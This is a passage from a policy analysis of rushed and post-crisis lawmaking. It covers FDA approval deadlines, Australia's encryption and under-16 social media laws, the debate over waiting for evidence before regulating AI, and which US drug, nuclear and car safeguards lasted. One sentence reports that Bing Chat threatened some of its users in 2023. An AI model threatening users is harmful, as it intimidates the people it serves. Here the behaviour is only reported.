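| Serious safety problems, revised figures (July 2008) | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

These figures come from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A serious problem here means a black-box warning or a complete withdrawal. The revision narrowed the gap from nearly five times the rate to three times. The percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed classifications could change them noticeably.

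Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with data on 337 drugs. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. They suggest that reviewers under pressure may cut short the final stage, when they decide on the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data set still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. An unusual chemistry, for example, would be a confounding variable if it both delayed a drug's review and made the drug dangerous. When they used what they considered clean data, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist in 2008, so he had inside knowledge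 of the records but also an interest in defending his employer.

Other research is mixed. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This counts against the view that faster review made drugs more dangerous overall, but deadlines could have harmed some decisions while the extra reviewers improved others. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that most easily quantified information from a review does not predict later problems. If reviewers can't detect these problems beforehand, more time would not help them. But Patient Care Online's *Drug Safety, Post-FDA Approval* reports that a study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 again linked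 approval near a deadline to more safety events.

The best evidence against the confounding objection comes from deadlines not set by law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals fell in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. The researchers found no sign that drugs approved in December were more complicated or had been under review for longer, so difficult cases delayed until the end of the year probably do not explain the pattern.

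They estimate very roughly that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They acknowledge that they could not count the patients whom earlier approval helped, and that rushing might be beneficial if regulators are normally too cautious. Time pressure probably lets more dangerous decisions through, though this is still disputed.

### Australia's encryption access law

In July 2017 a reporter asked Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, whether mathematics would defeat his plan to give police access to encrypted messages. He answered that the laws of mathematics were commendable, but that the only law that applied in Australia was Australian law. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and on many services the company has no key.

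The government published a draft bill in August 2018 and gave the public four weeks to comment. It introduced the bill in Parliament ten days after comments closed. A parliamentary committee on intelligence and security was still hearing evidence in November when a man killed one person in a knife attack in Melbourne. Police then arrested three other men accused of planning an attack. Ministers urged the committee to finish early so that the powers would be available over Christmas. The committee reported on December 5. The next day, the last sitting day of the year, the government introduced 173 amendments and both houses passed the bill. The Labor opposition dropped its own amendments in the Senate to avoid delaying the vote. A year later, it put its changes into a separate bill, which did not pass.

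The Assistance and Access Act lets agencies ask companies for technical help, order them to use abilities they already have, or order them to build new ones. Engineers had warned that a weakness made for one suspect is hard to confine to that person. For example, an update that disables the lock on one phone might also work on millions of identical phones, and a criminal who stole the update could use it on them.

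The act partly reflects this advice. Section 317ZG prohibits orders that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its security or leave one unrepaired. It also prohibits orders to build a new ability to decrypt messages if this would weaken encryption in general. The late amendments defined a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and excluded a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. But the act still bars a selective weakness that is likely to endanger other people's information. A company ordered to build something new can also demand an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge.

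The final text followed the engineers' advice against general weaknesses, but its definition assumes that a weakness can be kept selective in at least some cases, which the engineers doubted anyone could do reliably. Time ran out, but experts also disagreed with each other. Mike Burgess, who then led Australia's signals intelligence agency, publicly argued that the act would not force companies to make everyone's communications insecure, so ministers could cite a technically qualified ally. Two more weeks might not have changed the ministers' minds, but outside engineers could have tested the new definition before it became law.

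### Australia's social media ban

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 began as a state proposal. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that he took up the issue after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Other researchers dispute this, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, who argued in a *Nature* review of the book that the research did not support his claim of cause and effect. Malinauskas asked Robert French, a former chief justice, to work out how a ban could operate. French was well qualified to do this, but other experts were needed to judge whether a ban would help children.

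In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other specialists sent an open letter to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese opposing a ban on young people using social media, which they called too blunt an instrument. They argued that a ban would give platforms little reason to become safer for the young people who remained on them, and that it could cut children off from friends and support. They wanted safety standards for the platforms instead. A parliamentary inquiry into social media reported in November without recommending a ban.

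The government introduced its bill on November 21, 2024. A Senate committee accepted submissions for about one day, received roughly 15,000, and held a single short hearing. It reported on November 26, too soon for anyone to have read the submissions properly, and Parliament passed the bill on November 29. The government had heard experts' general objections weeks earlier, so the deadline mainly prevented advice on the bill's wording, including what counted as the "reasonable steps" that platforms had to take to keep children out.

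The government had commissioned a trial of ways to check a user's age, but the final report appeared in August 2025, after the vote. It concluded that age checks were feasible but that no single method suited every situation, and that estimates from a photograph were less reliable close to the age limit. The ban did not start until December 10, 2025, which left time to use these findings. The delay also gave the government time to reconsider its plan to exempt YouTube, a plan TikTok called a sweetheart deal. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, advised against the exemption in June 2025, and the government dropped it in July.

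In January 2026 Australia's regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to children under 16. This is strong evidence that the companies acted, but the total is a poor guide to how many children lost access. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged eight to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or belonged to children with accounts on several services. A child who lost one account may also have opened another with a false age. To judge whether the ban improved children's mental health, researchers would need to follow children over time and compare them with a suitable group elsewhere.

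### The case against waiting for evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that governments have often done harm by waiting for more evidence before they regulate, because demanding more evidence can be a way to prevent regulation.

AI companies know the most about their own systems' failures and have reasons not to disclose them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could learn from. Lawyers commonly advise companies to avoid putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email can later help someone sue. Research outside the companies also has gaps. Social harms are harder to measure than a model's test scores, and an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers found far more concern with performance than with users' rights or ethics. Policymakers who wait for published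 proof will therefore tend to neglect risks that nobody had a reason to study.

Evidence can also look reassuring until a disaster happens, because there are no statistics on a kind of accident that has never occurred. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986.

Opponents of rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change repeatedly promoted doubt and asked for more research. Casper and colleagues present three undated quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess their origins. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed California's S.B. 1047. S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco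 who had helped the company's campaign of denial, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay."

There is a serious case for requiring stronger evidence. In his veto message on the California bill, Governor Newsom asked for rules based on empirical evidence. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no past data exist to calibrate estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. If so, a government that acts on such estimates could impose large costs for no benefit. Casper and colleagues accept this argument against limits on what developers can build, but not against duties to test and document. They expect objections that such duties are burdensome and will lead to stricter rules. They reply that large developers have already promised to do many of these things, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people.

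Similar wording in 1965 and 2024 does not by itself prove much. The doctor who asked for patience in 1965 was discounting existing evidence, because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. People who made the same request about AI in 2024 had less evidence to discount. The comparison is more useful as a warning to ask what evidence would satisfy someone who wants to wait, and who will collect it. If neither question has an answer, the safety researchers have lost their influence without any vote. Such delay can also lead to haste, because legislators who act only after an accident have neither the evidence nor the time to gather it.

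### When overruling experts is justified

Elected officials are entitled to reject expert advice, and doing so is sometimes sensible, depending largely on what kind of question the experts were answering. Drug reviewers can estimate how many extra side effects a faster process will cause, but they have no special authority over how many of them patients should accept in return for earlier treatment. In the encryption case, politicians could decide how much privacy to give up for a better chance of stopping an attack, but whether a weakness can be confined to one phone was a technical question that a vote could not settle.

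Officials should also be able to show that they considered the advice. Experts must have seen something close to the actual text, and someone must have answered their main objection with reasons others could check. Australia's government only partly met this standard with its social media ban. It knew that specialists opposed a ban, but it took submissions on the bill for only one day, which gave them no real opportunity to comment. To be fair, officials should also hold both sides to the same standard of proof. A minister who dismisses critics' evidence as only correlational should not rely on correlations to support the ban.

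Urgency can excuse skipping a consultation if officials consult afterward and are willing to change the rule. The Australian ban includes an independent review within two years of its start. That review could correct a mistake if researchers collect data on children's wellbeing as well as on closed accounts, and if the government has not decided the findings in advance.

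## Which expert safeguards survived in drug, nuclear and car safety law?

American laws on drugs, nuclear power and cars have a longer record than Australia's recent social media ban. They too followed scandals and accidents that revived older proposals. Congress passed drug laws in 1938 and 1962 and a car safety law in 1966. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, most of the changes came from the nuclear regulator and the industry. Some of the experts' proposals from these episodes are still in force. Others disappeared within months, and a few came back decades after Congress or an agency had rejected them.

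### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the fall of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibacterial medicine, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Its manufacturer, the S. E. Massengill Company, had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without checking whether the mixture was toxic. The company had no duty to check, because the drug law of 1906 let anyone sell a new medicine without government approval. FDA officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the liquid contained alcohol.

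By then a reform bill had been stuck in Congress for four years. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists changes the agency wanted in the early 1930s, including quality standards for food, a ban on false claims about what a drug could treat, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, cites congressional hearings on successive versions of the bill in 1933, 1934 and 1935. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the bill, describes a five-year struggle between rival interest groups.

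These bills had not focused on government review of new drugs before sale. After the deaths, Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace, whose department then included the FDA, asked Congress to require a license for every new drug. Congress adopted a weaker version, under which a company had to send the FDA evidence that its drug was safe but could normally start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

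Carpenter and Sin describe a "tragedy narrative," common in research on regulation, in which a dramatic event arouses the public and elected officials respond with new rules. The main alternative is capture theory, in which regulation serves the industry it covers. The tragedy explains the 1938 act's clause on new drugs much better than it explains the rest of the act, most of which was written before the elixir.

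Congress passed most of the FDA's list, with the important exception of control over advertising. Drug makers and advertisers preferred that the Federal Trade Commission have that power, as they expected it to be more lenient, and Congress gave it to the commission in a separate law three months before the drug act.

Ten years later, companies still had to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. The right to inspect factories had been law for 14 years when the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that its wording was too vague to support criminal charges against a company president who had refused to let inspectors in. Congress rewrote the clause the following year to make it enforceable.

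### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report on antibiotics that had raised similar concerns. The report found that by 1956 three manufacturers produced 47.4 percent of all antibiotics, and that marketing accounted for between a third and a half of the price.

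In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. The drug industry fought the patent clauses hardest. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed them and weakened much of the rest.

A month later, the American public learned about thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad had linked to thousands of severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more safety data and kept the drug off the US market. The public's admiration for her revived Kefauver's bill. FDA staff drafted new provisions for it, both houses passed it unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 1962, according to a history by the FDA.

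The bill's testing provisions survived because of the scandal, since a drug that harmed babies was a strong argument for better testing. But the scandal had no obvious connection to prices, and the patent clauses, which had been Kefauver's main purpose, were not restored.

Even the testing requirement did not quite fit the thalidomide case. A duty to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was dangerous but worked as a sedative. Kelsey had stopped it using the safety requirement that Congress enacted after the elixir deaths.

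Other clauses addressed the harm more directly. About 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in loosely supervised trials, and according to the FDA's history, 17 births of deformed infants in the country were linked to the drug. The new law required researchers to get informed consent from people in trials and companies to report serious side effects. Requiring proof of effectiveness also makes sense on safety grounds, because a small risk of nerve damage may be acceptable in a drug that cures a fatal infection but not in one that does nothing.

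The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 87-781* (1962) requires a company to support its claims with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. That phrase was open to interpretation. A doctor might consider an investigation adequate if 50 patients took a drug and most of them recovered, even though many would have recovered without it. The FDA resolved this in a 1970 rule that specified what a controlled study needs, including a comparison group and steps to reduce bias.

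The agency needed the definition because the law also covered drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) recounts how outside reviewers reassessed these drugs during the 1960s. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up panels of specialists to read the evidence behind each claim. By 1984 the FDA had classified 2,225 products as effective and 1,051, nearly a third of the total, as ineffective, with 167 undecided.

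Panalba was a popular combination of two antibiotics. National Academy of Sciences reviewers found no good evidence that it worked better than one of its ingredients alone, and the FDA moved to withdraw it in 1969. Its manufacturer, Upjohn, sued, arguing that years of successful use by doctors were enough proof that it worked. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1970, and the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's stricter standard in 1973.

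The review might have taken much longer without outside pressure. The American Public Health Association sued the FDA for leaving ineffective drugs on sale, and in 1972, ten years after the law passed, a federal judge ordered the agency to finish the review on a schedule. The law's most important safeguard was still only partly in use at that point.

The 1962 law also repaired two weaknesses of the 1938 act. Companies had been able to start selling a drug if the FDA let a deadline pass, but now the agency had to approve each drug before it was sold. Congress moved control of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA, which had first asked for authority over advertising about 30 years earlier.

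### What the Kemeny Commission asked for after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel did not make this clear, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, less than 20 curies escaped. But about 144,000 people left the area over five days, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors.

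Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission (1979) delivered its report on October 30, so it had more than six months to study the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* points out that GAO's earlier reports had already identified many of the problems the commission found.

The NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) reports what had happened to each recommendation after ten years. Because the NRC wrote it, its assessment of the work is probably generous, but it openly reports the proposals that the agency had rejected.

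Most of the changes to training and equipment lasted. Operators had to pass harder examinations and practice on simulators. Every plant reviewed its control room for displays that could mislead the staff. A limited program of resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, became permanent at all commercial plants, according to another NRC history. The NRC could make most of these changes under its existing powers.

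Evacuation planning survived too, but with much more conflict. In 1980 the NRC began to require a plan to protect everyone within about ten miles of a plant. The agency could not force state and local governments to cooperate, and opponents of two new plants realized that a state could block a license by refusing to plan. New York did this at Shoreham on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to run it commercially. Massachusetts tried the same at Seabrook, across the border in New Hampshire. The NRC responded in 1988 with a rule that let it assume officials would help in a real emergency. Plants still needed a plan, but a state could no longer block a license as easily by refusing to take part, and Seabrook got its license in 1990.

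The NRC and Congress were much less willing to change who ran the agency. Kemeny's group wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Four of the five commissioners opposed this, and Carter instead gave the chairman more authority, a compromise that GAO supported. The Senate voted for a single administrator in 1988, but the House did not act.

The commission also wanted a permanent outside committee to watch both the NRC and the industry. Carter created a committee by executive order in March 1980, but it ended after issuing a report in July 1981. In 1984 Congress had the NRC study whether an independent body should investigate accidents. The laboratory that did the study recommended a new office of nuclear safety, established by statute, but the NRC decided its existing arrangements were good enough.

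Kemeny's group wanted the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside specialists, to be able to argue its case in licensing hearings. The committee turned this power down. Both it and the NRC thought that the change would turn independent advisers into litigants. The committee did get the right to propose new safety rules, and the NRC must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. However, the committee's staff shrank during the 1980s, which made this right harder to use.

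Two protections for nearby residents also failed. The NRC left its basic siting rule unchanged, although the commission had asked it to keep new plants away from population centers as much as possible. Plant workers received potassium iodide tablets, which can stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. But in 1985 the government decided not to require supplies for the public, because it considered evacuation more useful and a national stockpile poor value for money. In 2001 the NRC changed its rules to make states consider the tablets, and it began offering them free to states near reactors.

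Critics doubted that the reforms had made the regulator tough enough. The Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. The Kemeny Commission had asked for deadlines to resolve such issues, so this recommendation, though accepted, may have had little effect on the hardest cases.

### The industry's own inspectors

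Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. The accident had shown executives that one badly run plant was a danger to every nuclear company, because another accident could turn the public against the whole industry. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant, and it accredits the programs that train operators.

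Slides published by CSIS describe how INPO gets companies to listen. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. If managers don't fix the problems, INPO takes its complaint to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it.

Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of each other* and concluded that INPO was a powerful force for change. His account is the best evidence for INPO, but INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules at the same time. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. This encourages engineers to be candid, but residents near a plant can't see whether it got a bad rating.

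### The return of probabilistic risk assessment

Before Three Mile Island, NRC engineers mostly imagined credible accidents and required several layers of protection against them. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers instead start from a disaster, such as a melted core, work backward through every combination of failures that could cause it, and estimate the probability of each.

Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times a plant needs them. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But if the cables for both pumps run through one room, and a fire there disables both once in 1,000 times, the probability that both fail rises to about 0.0011, or 11 times the first estimate. Such shared causes are easy to miss. In 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks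 and started a fire that burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first major study of this kind in the nuclear industry, published in the same year. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than engineers had assumed. But the government had sponsored it partly to reassure the public, and its summary presented very low accident probabilities with far too much confidence. In 1978, a committee of outside experts praised the study's method but criticized its numbers. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, which had "a chilling effect on the staff," one official recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*.

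Two months later, a small leak and a series of operator errors destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified this kind of accident, though not the exact sequence of events. Investigators called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC went ahead with its already planned research on improving the method.

The NRC did not adopt a policy of applying risk assessment broadly until 1995, 16 years after the accident. In the 1980s, estimates of the chance of a core melt could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and in 1985 GAO praised the NRC for using them cautiously.

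By then the industry also wanted the NRC to use risk estimates, partly for a different reason. In the early 1980s companies had used risk studies to argue against new rules on severe accidents, according to an NRC history of the method. In 1994 a consulting firm complained in a report for an industry group that the NRC spent too much effort on matters with little bearing on safety. In its 1995 policy, the NRC promised both better safety decisions and fewer "unnecessary burdens" on companies. The method that safety researchers had promoted survived in part because it could also justify removing requirements. But the NRC did not rely on risk estimates alone. In 1997 it required a containment spray system in a new reactor design even though the estimates suggested that the design was safe enough without one.

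### Seat belts, airbags and recalls

Doctors and engineers had argued since the 1940s that better-designed cars would save people in crashes, but American safety campaigns mostly promoted careful driving. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* brought the engineering argument to a wide audience in 1965. In March 1966, the president of General Motors admitted to a Senate subcommittee that his company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. The scandal embarrassed the industry while Congress was already considering a bill, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed unanimously that summer.

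The act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. It also created an agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's first head, William Haddon, was a physician who studied injuries as other doctors studied disease. He wanted protection that worked even when people were careless.

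Airbags fitted this approach because most Americans did not wear seat belts. In 1969 NHTSA proposed requiring inflatable restraints, and its 1970 standard called for automatic protection in new cars within a few years. Carmakers objected that the technology was expensive and not ready. Ford's leaders complained to President Richard Nixon in April 1971, and the White House pressed NHTSA to delay the requirement and accept a cheaper alternative.

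The alternative was the ignition interlock. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), from August 15, 1973, new cars would start only if the driver was seated and the front seat belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. A buzzer sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip. Engineers designed the system to stop people from getting around it by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

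Drivers hated the interlock. Some found that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat stopped the car from starting. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, has said that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre," when Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate. In October 1974, after the requirement had lasted about 14 months, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

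Congress removed the limit on seat belt buzzers in 2012, but *49 U.S.C. § 30124*, as of November 2024, still forbids a federal standard that requires an interlock. Drivers might accept a gentler design today. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, reported in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80 percent of participants found a device acceptable if it locked the gearshift until they buckled up. Only 32 percent favored one that stopped the engine from starting.

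The airbag requirement took much longer to settle:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1972 | A court sends the standard back because its crash-test dummy is not precise enough |
| 1974 | Congress gives itself a chance to veto any new rule for automatic restraints |
| 1977 | The Carter administration requires airbags or automatic belts, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancels the rule |
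| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds that the agency did not justify the cancellation |
| 1984 | The government brings the requirement back, but will drop it if enough states require people to wear belts |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year |

State Farm, an insurance company, brought the case that reached the Supreme Court in 1983. The justices held that an agency needs good reasons to withdraw a safety rule, just as it does to issue one. They also found that NHTSA had not even considered requiring airbags alone when it decided that automatic belts might not work. They did not say that the government had to require airbags.

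The airbag requirement survived politically but still needed technical correction. Its advocates were right about the main benefit, and NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. But the advocates missed a serious danger. Early airbags inflated with enough force to protect an average man who was not wearing a belt, and they killed children and small adults who sat too close. NHTSA let manufacturers reduce the force in 1997. In 2000 it required more sophisticated designs, which it phased in for cars built from September 2003.

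Recall rules fared better than the interlock. The 1966 act made manufacturers warn owners about defects, but owners could still have to pay for repairs. In 1974, Congress required manufacturers to fix safety defects for free, in the same law that banned the interlock.

Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), explain why recalls came to dominate NHTSA's work. When the agency wrote a standard for future cars, judges expected it to defend in technical detail its predictions about how people and equipment would behave. A recall required only evidence that parts were already breaking. Politicians also liked recalls because they helped particular owners with particular cars. Mashaw and Harfst regret the change, since the early standards had saved many lives and they found little evidence that recalls did, so recalls were easier to keep than standards but probably less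 effective.

### How the safeguards fared

| Safeguard | Final text and enactment | Implementation | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review of new drugs | Enacted in 1938, but without the license that officials wanted | In use at once | Congress required approval in 1962 |
| FDA control of drug advertising | Left out in 1938 | None under the FDA | Congress gave it to the FDA for prescription drugs in 1962 |
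| Licensing of drug patents to competitors | Removed before the 1962 vote | None | Never restored in Kefauver's form |
| Proof that drugs work | Enacted in 1962 | Slow, with a rule in 1970 and a court order in 1972 | Upheld by the Supreme Court in 1973 |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | NRC program | Permanent at all plants after 1979 | Still in place |
| Evacuation plans near reactors | NRC rule of 1980 | In use, but some states refused to help | NRC limited the states' leverage in 1988 |
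| Outside committee on nuclear safety | Executive order of 1980 | One report | Abolished after July 1981 |
| Seat-belt interlock | NHTSA standard | In new cars from August 1973 | Banned by Congress in October 1974 |
| Airbags | NHTSA standard | Repeatedly delayed | Canceled in 1981, then required by Congress in 1991 |
| Car recalls | Notice to owners enacted in 1966 | In use | Free repairs added in 1974 |

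Congress and the agencies accepted a good deal of testing, training and reporting, but resisted proposals to redistribute power. They rejected the patent clauses and the single nuclear administrator, and quickly dropped the outside committee. Opponents of such proposals know exactly what they would lose. A disaster also makes it easier to argue for testing a product than for reorganizing its regulator.

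The interlock is the only safeguard in the table that disappeared because ordinary people objected to it. It inconvenienced millions of drivers every day before they had seen any benefit. Drug testing costs much more, but patients do not encounter it directly.

Outside organizations sometimes protected a safeguard when the responsible agency hesitated or reversed its decision. The public health association forced the FDA to complete its drug review, and State Farm saved the airbag rule. Both could do this because they had a statute to enforce in court. The outside committee on nuclear safety was based on an executive order, so nobody could sue to keep it.

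These patterns are suggestive at best. All the cases are American, and each involved an agency with technical staff and broad powers. They are also well known largely because much of the law lasted, so studying disasters that led to no legislation could support different conclusions.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010 is a counterexample. An explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Barack Obama appointed an expert commission, as Carter had in 1979, and it invited INPO officials to testify. William Reilly, one of the commission's chairmen, said the oil industry might need a body like INPO in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)). The House passed a drilling safety bill that July by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never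 voted on it.

Congress passed a major law within 17 months of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It passed no comparable law on drilling safety after the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill, and in 2012 former members of the commission gave Congress a grade of D. The industry created a safety center but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, which the commission had warned was too close to the companies to police them. The Interior Department tightened its own rules instead. In 2016 it required government-approved inspectors to check blowout preventers, the equipment that had failed on the rig. In 2019, under a new president, the department dropped the requirement that the government approve the inspectors.

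## Is law made after a crisis worse law, and does it last?

Two American law professors disagree about whether rules made after a disaster usually weaken with time, as the offshore drilling rule did. Roberta Romano of Yale argues that Congress writes bad rules in a crisis and then finds them very hard to remove. John Coffee of Columbia argues that Congress can overcome organized opposition only in a crisis, and that the protections it passes are too easy to remove.

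The debate over lawmaking after a crisis is mainly about two financial laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting frauds at several large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the banking crisis of 2008.

### The research behind Sarbanes-Oxley

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after revealing that its accounts were false. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. The Senate voted in July, after an even larger fraud came to light at WorldCom, a telephone company. By late that month the S&P 500 index of American shares had lost more than a third of its value in a year, and congressional elections were less than four months away. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

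Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, collected the studies relevant to each of four provisions that set rules for how companies run themselves. Earlier federal law had mostly regulated what companies disclose.

| Provision | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the board committee that oversees the audit | 16 | 10 found no benefit from complete independence, 5 found a benefit, and 1 was inconsistent |
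| A company may not buy certain other services, such as designing its financial computer systems, from its auditor | 25 | 19 found no harm to audits, including 3 that found an improvement; 5 found harm, and 1 found it in only one version of its analysis |
| A company may not lend money to its directors or executives | 1 | Loans slightly increased the number of shares that executives owned |
| The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts | 2 | One found no effect on share prices, and the other found a rise for banks that certified early |

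Researchers can't directly observe whether an auditor has been too lenient with a client, so most looked for signs in the client's accounts. One sign is an unusual level of accruals, which are entries that record income and costs when a company earns or incurs them rather than when cash changes hands. Researchers predict a company's accruals with a statistical model, and if the reported figure is far from the prediction, managers may have manipulated the profits. If consulting fees make auditors lenient, companies that pay their auditors a lot for consulting should show larger gaps. Richard Frankel and colleagues found this pattern in the best-known study of the question, but it disappeared when other researchers refined the model.

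An expert panel had also reviewed 126 audits in detail before Enron failed. In 37 of them the auditor had sold the client other services besides tax work, and the panel found no case in which this had damaged the audit. Congress later banned such services, but the idea predated Enron's collapse. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had campaigned for a full ban and settled for a partial one in November 2000. Enron then became a powerful example for supporters of a ban, because it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit.

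The loan ban was more clearly a product of haste. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose loans to executives. On the Senate floor, two senators proposed a complete ban, and the Senate adopted it without debate. Romano calls the ban "self-evidently a public policy error" because loans often helped executives buy shares, which gave them a reason to care about the company's value. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one study. In that study, a loan large enough to buy 100 shares increased an executive's holding by only eight on average, and the researchers did not check whether the same result could be achieved more cheaply.

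Her evidence on audit committees and consulting is better, but also limited. She acknowledges that much of the research appeared after the vote, though she thinks enough was available to make Congress hesitate. She also accepts that these studies can't prove causation, because well-run companies may choose different directors in the first place. Congress wanted to prevent frauds on Enron's scale, but these are so rare that a study of a few hundred ordinary companies could easily miss a rule's effect on them.

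Romano blames the political conditions for the lack of scrutiny. The scandals had discredited the accountants and business groups who would normally have challenged the bill, and Republicans feared voters would see them as obstructive. Her critics accept part of this account. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the act was unevenly drafted and skipped some of the usual vetting, but thought it had improved how companies were run. He considered the data on costs and benefits unsettled.

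### Romano's case for expiry dates

Romano does not expect legislators to stay calm in a crisis, because they want to be reelected. She proposes that emergency laws should contain a sunset clause, so that Congress has to look at them again once the markets have settled and more information is available. She considers three ways to organize the review:

- Congress reviews the law itself, which could overload its schedule.
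- The agency that enforces the law reviews it after three or four years and must consider the academic research, but it is likely to favor keeping its own powers.
- A committee of academics, investors and industry representatives reviews the law and reports to Congress or the agency. She thinks this committee would be the most objective.

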